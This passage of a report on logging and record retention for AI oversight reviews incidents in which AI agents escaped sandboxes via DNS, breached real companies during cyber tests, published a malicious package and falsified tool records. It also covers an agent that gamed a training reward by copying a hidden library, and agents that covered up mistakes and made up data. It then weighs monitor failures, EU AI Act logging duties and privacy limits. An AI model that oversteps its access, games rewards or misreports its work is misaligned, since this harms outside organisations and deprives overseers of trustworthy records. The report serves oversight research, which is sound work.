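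OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS. The monitor had not rated all of them as severely as OpenAI expected. Some alerts had also been misread as failed attempts to reach the outside because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, even though its requests had left the sandbox. The monitor caught a new kind of escape quickly, which is better evidence of its ability to detect escapes than the July replay. But its severity ratings were unreliable, and the detection did not lead to a quick stop.

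### Anthropic's search for breaches

After OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched for similar incidents in 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three, each involving unauthorised access to a different organisation's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

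All three occurred in exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. Opus 4.7 couldn't find the simulated company, so it attacked the real one in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later.

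The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* reports that Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on July 23. The company disclosed the breaches a week later. Two of the three organisations didn't know about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them on July 27, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*.

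These transcripts would have been hard to judge on their own. Attacking a company is expected in a hacking exercise, and according to the prompt, nothing outside the test environment was reachable. In two of the four Opus runs, Claude concluded that the real company was a deliberate part of the test. A monitor that relied on the prompt could have made the same mistake. To recognise the breach, a reader needed to know that the machines were online, which is a good reason to store a record of each run's actual network connections with its transcript.

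The first search also depended on Anthropic knowing which runs could have reached the internet, which the configuration error had obscured. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* that a later, broader search found four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. This search covered about 3,400 times as many records as the July review, which had found three incidents. The small increase suggests that the original selection was fairly good.

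A search on this scale can't depend on a single check. If a scanner wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, it would return about 48,000 false results from 481 million. Separating these from the handful of real cases would require a more accurate model, network records or human reviewers. Each further check can also discard a real case, so the number of confirmed incidents, like METR's count of falsified records, is a minimum.

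### OpenAI's review of past activity

In its first large search, OpenAI looked for causes by reviewing the chains of thought, actions and final outputs in millions of training and evaluation runs. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over time. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

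Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it copy the hidden original, submitted the copy and received a high reward. A security alert would not have shown that the exploit was rewarded, so OpenAI needed both the transcript and the reward. It also needed ordinary runs as well as bad ones to calculate how often the behaviour occurred and how that rate changed.

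These searches, and any monitor that relies on the same transcripts, depend on accurate records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, though all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI may have missed these cases or may not count them.

OpenAI also began looking for other outside systems that its agents had affected. The search covers 50 petabytes of records and costs over $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. OpenAI is going through the records month by month using AI tools. It is looking for cases where models reached or changed websites, or handled passwords and other credentials, according to elbalad.news' *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI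 تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*. OpenAI estimates that one person would need 66 million years to read the records without a break.

The budget is large but doesn't allow a close reading of everything. METR's investigators used about $300 of model access per transcript to make a dozen passes over unusually long runs. At that price, $500,000 a day would pay for about 1,700 transcripts. OpenAI's own costs are probably much lower, but a search of 50 petabytes almost certainly has to begin with cheap filters. Incidents that those filters miss may stay hidden, however good the later analysis is.

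Two Australian cases show how long the search can take. On June 18, an agent looking for public spending on medicines got into a Medicare statistics portal and read files that weren't public. OpenAI found this on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10. Also in June, agents accessed non-public historical bushfire data on a New South Wales government site. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI discovered this only on September 29 and disclosed it on October 2, after a 48-hour review. It was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI had sent a notification about since September.

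The search has also turned up problems unrelated to hacking. Agents sent 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside image hosts, according to Báo Gia Lai's *AI agent của OpenAI tự ý đăng 53 ảnh người dùng ChatGPT*. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, but not to share it with other companies.

OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" on September 16, including models that covered up mistakes or made up data. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations, though a notification doesn't necessarily mean that an agent entered a system or read private information. Mother Jones, citing Axios, puts the combined number of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of thousands, most of them not known to have caused harm. These are counts of disclosed cases, notified organisations and possible incidents, so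 comparing them would not show whether the problem is growing. The review was still under way in early October, and OpenAI expected to find more cases.

### Graders that had read the chain of thought

OpenAI searched its training records for a different kind of mistake, rewards that depended on a model's chain of thought. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model produces, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's policy is to score only the model's answer and actions, because models penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide it, a risk that Ezell and colleagues noted.

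A new automated system detected that some graders had accidentally received *c*. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI disclosed this on May 7, 2026, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community forum. GPT-5.1 had come out the previous November, so its case went undisclosed for about six months after release.

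In March, OpenAI was also using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its coding agents, many of which presumably ran on the same model. In its tests, OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review the evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the investigation removed 80% of the additional concern its reviewer would otherwise have had.

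A transcript of an agent's behaviour would not reveal this mistake by itself. Finding it requires knowing exactly what text the grader received, just as auditing a monitor requires its raw input. A training log that kept only the final reward would look the same whether or not the grader's input included the reasoning.

### How long the evidence had to survive

The delays below run from the event to its discovery, except for the graders, where only the date of disclosure is available.

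| Event | Found by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest breach by Claude, in April | Review of 141,006 evaluation runs | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Access to the Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI's review of past activity | About 8 weeks |
| Access to bushfire data in New South Wales | OpenAI's review of past activity | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Chains of thought shown to graders | Automated search of training runs | About 6 months from GPT-5.1's release to disclosure |
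| Access to an outside chatbot on September 20 | Live monitor | 15 minutes |

If the companies had deleted transcripts after 30 days, they would have lost the evidence for all three breaches in the table. Keeping them for 60 days would have preserved only the evidence for the Medicare case. The live monitor was thousands of times faster, but it could detect behaviour only where it was connected and only if someone had thought to look for it. A company can't know in advance which old runs it will need, because a future incident may prompt the search.

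A log of only alerts would have helped little in most of these searches. It would have contained nothing about the three organisations that Claude breached, since Anthropic learned of the configuration error only through the additional monitoring it began in July. For the attack on Hugging Face, it would have included the port sweep on June 27 and the later alarms, but not the notes that agents had exchanged since May or the reasoning behind them. For the DNS cases, it would have kept the monitor's low severity ratings but not the requests that showed they were wrong.

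Anyone who can get the transcripts can also use them to dispute the company's interpretation. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders can now examine OpenAI's replay claim only if OpenAI gives them the monitor and the runs.

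People decided to let the evaluation continue after June 27, in conversations that may not have left any record. Even complete transcripts of what the agents did that day would not show why. OpenAI has since begun to define who must respond to such alerts and who can stop a run. A later investigator will be able to judge whether those rules worked only if the people on call write down their reasons when they decide not to stop a run.

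## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the limits set by privacy

The European Union's AI Act will soon require some companies to keep the logs of certain systems for at least six months. That is long enough to have preserved the evidence of the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic found only months after they happened. Privacy law and customer contracts often push companies to delete the same records sooner.

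### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

The Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An agent that screens job applications would be covered, but a general coding agent would usually fall outside both annexes, so the Act probably wouldn't require logs from Claude Code's auto mode.

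The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the main rule, which is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may lead to a risk or to a substantial modification of the system
- helping the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it after release
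- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new parser or monitor model could qualify, so their versions are worth logging.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as one that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. If the system fails to match a wanted person, this list doesn't require it to keep the image, so an investigator may have no way to check the error.

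*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and *Article 26*, paragraph 6 (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under their control and applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

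### The new dates and testing before release

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but the EU delayed them with an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems.

Older systems may stay exempt for longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A hiring agent released in November 2027 could therefore run for years without any logging duty under Article 12.

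The Act may also exclude the kind of testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank CEP, Anselm Küsters says that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model internally. Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once those models are on the market. Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the attack to the EU's AI Office.

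His argument seems strong for the unreleased model, which ran about 95% of the agents. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe. Internal use isn't always exempt. The Act's definition of "putting into service", reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, includes a company's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. A bank that builds an agent to assess loans would be covered even if it used the agent only in its own offices.

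Küsters points out that the most demanding tests take place before release, and that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from such tests. The exemption also covers work where privacy is usually a weaker reason to delete records, because most evaluation runs involve no customers. Some training runs do contain personal data, however. OpenAI's agents, for example, sent ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts.

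### A misparsed answer under Article 12

Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applications, with a monitor that checks each rejection for signs of discrimination. The monitor must answer ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE. For one rejection, it returns "UNACCEPTABLE", the parser finds "ACCEPTABLE" inside that word, and the agent sends the rejection. The log contains the time, the application number, the verdict "acceptable" and the action taken.

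The provider could reasonably claim that this log complies. The system recorded the event automatically, and Article 12 doesn't define an event or mention raw outputs. It requires only a level of traceability that is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

A regulator could reply that the log fails the first of the three purposes, identifying situations that may lead to a risk. When the system treats a monitor's objections as approval, it creates such a situation, and nobody could identify it from a log that contains only "acceptable". On this reading, the provider must keep the raw output, or at least make the system capable of recording it. This seems the better reading, since the purposes would mean little if a log could omit the only evidence of a fault. But a company could follow the narrower reading in good faith.

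Engineers and researchers already disagree about how much the Article requires. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, treats logging each model call with its metadata as a way to meet all three purposes. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors aren't enough when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for a decision or to people not exercising the oversight they were supposed to. Such logs would miss, for example, OpenAI's decision to let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert.

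Even on the stricter reading, the Act's wording could leave an investigator without the raw output in two cases. Article 12 requires the ability to record events, while Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs the system generates. If a deployer switches off detailed logging, it may have nothing detailed to keep. If the monitor is a hosted service that returns only a label, the raw output stays with another company, so it isn't in a log under the provider's or deployer's control.

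### The draft standard, ISO/IEC 24970

A technical standard could settle some of these questions. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sets requirements for logging events in AI systems and is linked to the AI Act. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

The draft groups the triggers for a log entry into three kinds:

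| Source of the trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits |

The draft defines a software error as an erroneous result from the use of a software product, which includes a misparse. But software can log only the errors it detects, so the software-error trigger would record parse failures and miss misparses. The trigger for the outcome of a user request would fire in both cases, but would help only if the log entry included the monitor's answer.

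The draft's introduction says that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that an event's relevance can change later. This supports keeping raw text, because a company that stores only selected fields has to guess what an investigator will need. The introduction also says that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow the system down.

The international standard isn't finished. National bodies could vote on the draft until February 2026, and Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. A European companion on logging, prEN 18229-1, was then open for comment. Smith explains that the European standard connects the international standard's technical content to the Act.

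The catalogue entry for the 2025 draft gives June 14, 2027 as the European publication date, less than six months before the first duties apply. The duties will probably start even if publication slips, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that are not tied to the standards, as Legal 500 notes.

### Data minimisation and zero retention

Many logs contain personal data, so they fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Another principle limits how long the organisation may keep that data in a form that identifies people.

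In the hiring example, the monitor's raw input might contain an applicant's whole CV, while its raw output might be a single word. Data minimisation is therefore a stronger objection to keeping the input than to keeping the output, though a monitor that explains its answers can repeat sensitive details, such as an applicant's illness.

*AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company can cite this minimum to justify keeping a log for five months, but the minimum doesn't determine what the log should contain. If Article 12 clearly required raw outputs, the company would have an obvious need to keep them. Because it doesn't, a cautious privacy officer could have them deleted and plausibly claim to comply with both the AI Act and privacy law.

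Some customers go further and buy zero retention, a contract under which the AI provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs after answering. Ezell and colleagues note that this may make it impossible to investigate an incident in detail, though strict eligibility rules could keep such contracts away from customers likely to misuse a model. Customers can still keep their own copies of what they sent and received. But if a safety classifier runs on the provider's servers and the customer never receives its output, there may be no copy of that output.

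Anthropic has narrowed this option for its most capable models. Since June 9, 2026, it has kept prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, even for customers with zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It says some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and a classifier that reads each request alone can't detect the pattern. When customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, their data stays there, so an investigator might have to approach Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic.

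For other business customers, Anthropic removes a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after the customer deletes it. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues described broadly similar terms at OpenAI, with a limited retention period and zero retention for approved customers. They also noted that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier so staff can find the relevant logs.

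### Scores that outlast the text

When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. These periods apply to both consumers and organisations. Anthropic can therefore still hold a score five years or more after deleting the conversation.

An older version of the terms, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, set a seven-year retention period for scores across all products and did not limit it to flagged chats. The current wording is narrower, which reduces the number of scores kept without the text they score.

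A classifier's score for a text *x* can be written as

*s* = *C*ₖ(*x*),

where *C*ₖ is version *k* of the classifier. Anyone with *x* can read it and judge whether the score is reasonable. They can also run the classifier again, or try a better one. Without *x*, none of this is possible, even if the company has carefully preserved the old classifier. A score of 0.91 could come from a request for help with a cyberattack, a novelist's dialogue or a bug.

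A company can count old scores, check them for a sudden change after a software update, or use them to notice that one account was flagged repeatedly. A score also reveals less about a person than a conversation does, but it still marks that person as a likely rule-breaker. Someone who disputes the mark in the fourth year can't show that it was wrong unless they kept the conversation themselves. A company could reduce this problem by recording a human reviewer's conclusion and reasons before it deletes the text, and by deleting unreviewed scores along with the text.

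### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Restricted access can slow an investigation even when the text still exists. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally made the model produce the wrong characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third, a fault in the compiler that translates code for Anthropic's chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next token.

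The first bug began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug much worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. Its privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

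It is unclear how much of the delay the privacy controls caused. At a rate of 0.8%, an engineer reading random conversations would have needed about 125 requests on average to find one affected by the first bug, and might not have recognised it. Comparing complaint rates between groups of servers would probably have worked better, without anyone having to read a conversation. Anthropic later published precise percentages of misrouted requests, so it evidently had the routing data or could reconstruct it.

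The other two bugs are better reasons to keep text. A program can search stored answers for unexpected characters without anyone reading them, and Anthropic has since added tests for such characters when it deploys new software. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 at all, so the original answer may be the only evidence of a fault like this.

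A safety classifier on the same servers could have had the same faults. One wrong character in a one-word verdict is enough to break parsing, and a pipeline that fails closed would have recorded more blocks. The logged label and server could have shown where the increase in blocks began, but not that the classifier had returned the word "safe" with a Thai letter in it.

### What storage costs

Cost is the other common reason to keep fewer records. Srikumar and Nguyen's objection that full logging is impractical at scale applies to both storing and processing records. The two costs are worth separating because storing text is much cheaper than having a model or a person read it.

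Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day with 100 monitored actions in each, or a million actions a day. Suppose also that each action adds 400 tokens to the transcript, and that the monitor reads the whole transcript so far every time and gives an answer averaging 200 tokens. The example also assumes that the record's other fields, such as times, versions and identifiers, take up 1 kilobyte, that a token takes 4 bytes, that the company keeps everything for 183 days, and that storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

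| What the company stores | Size after six months | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every raw input in full | 14.8 terabytes | $296 |
| Each transcript once | 293 gigabytes | $6 |
| Every raw output | 146 gigabytes | $3 |
| Other fields | 183 gigabytes | $4 |

The first row is so large because each input repeats the ones before it. If every action adds *a* tokens, storing the input separately at each of *n* steps takes *an*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while storing only the final transcript takes *an*. With 100 steps, the first method needs about 50 times as much space. If the company rebuilds raw inputs from the stored transcripts, as suggested earlier for auto mode, storing the full record would cost about $12 a month.

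Real costs could be far higher. Backups and a searchable index might multiply the total by ten, and screenshots or large files could take up far more space than the text. If a company had 10,000 runs a day and each produced 5 million tokens, like the long ones in the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts alone would take up 37 terabytes and cost about $730 a month to store. That is still a small fraction of what the company would spend on the model calls.

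Searching logs costs much more than storing them. At the same assumed price, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is reviewing would cost $1 million a month to store, while the search reportedly costs over $500,000 a day. A company can therefore afford to store most text and pay for analysis only when there is a reason to do it. Privacy is a much better reason than cost to delete ordinary text logs.

### Four ways to keep less

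The table compares four compromises, using the misparsed hiring verdict as the test. It assumes that nobody notices the error for four months.

| Compromise | Can an investigator find the misparse after four months? | Can they replay a new monitor over old runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 30 days, longer after an incident | No, unless another incident had already led the company to extend retention | Only the last 30 days |
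| Keep flagged and unparseable cases, plus 1% of other runs | Only if the run is in the sample | On the flagged runs and the sample |
| Keep redacted text for six months | Yes, if the redaction leaves the verdict intact | Yes, but on altered inputs |
| Keep everything for six months under sealed access | Yes | Yes |

Ezell and colleagues recommend the first, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions. It works well for failures that people notice quickly, but somebody then has to stop the deletion at once. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who leads responses to incidents involving unapproved AI tools, says logs start to roll over immediately. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often gone before her team arrives. Some companies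 have taken three days to discover that they couldn't find a log or had never kept it.

Sampling is an established method in network security, where engineers may log one packet in 1,000, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out. It works for common faults but not for single incidents. If a company keeps a share *f* of its runs at random and a parser bug affects *m* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

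1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

A 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of 300 affected runs, but a 10% chance if there are ten. If a rejected applicant complains about one decision, there is a 99% chance that the company has deleted the record. The company should sample whole runs, because a random sample of single steps would almost never preserve all the parts of a harmful sequence.

Keeping all flagged cases doesn't help with this misparse, because the system recorded the verdict as "acceptable". The company could instead keep every raw output and sample only the transcripts. An engineer could then run a corrected parser over all the outputs and find every misparse of this kind. In the example above, storing the outputs would cost $3 a month and sampling the transcripts would save less than $6 a month, so the main reason to sample them is to hold fewer CVs.

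Redaction, which removes or replaces identifying details, also protects applicants and usually leaves the monitor's verdict readable, but it makes the monitor's judgement harder to check. If the software blanks out a name, a nationality and a photograph, a reader may no longer be able to tell why the monitor suspected discrimination, and running the monitor again on the redacted text may give a different verdict. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for incident reports, while the developer keeps fuller ones for investigators who need them.

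Under sealed access, the company keeps the full text but lets almost nobody read it. Under Anthropic's policy for Mythos-class models, for example, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled path, and the system records every access in a log the reviewers can't change. A company could also let programs rerun the parser inside the sealed store and report only the number of changed verdicts, so engineers could find a misparse without reading anyone's CV.

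With sealed access, customers must trust the company's controls, and an outside investigator still needs the company's permission. Anthropic's version also keeps the data for only 30 days, unless its automated systems flag the content or the law requires Anthropic to keep it longer. If a classifier's "unsafe" were misread as "safe", the conversation would not be flagged, and Anthropic would delete the text on schedule.
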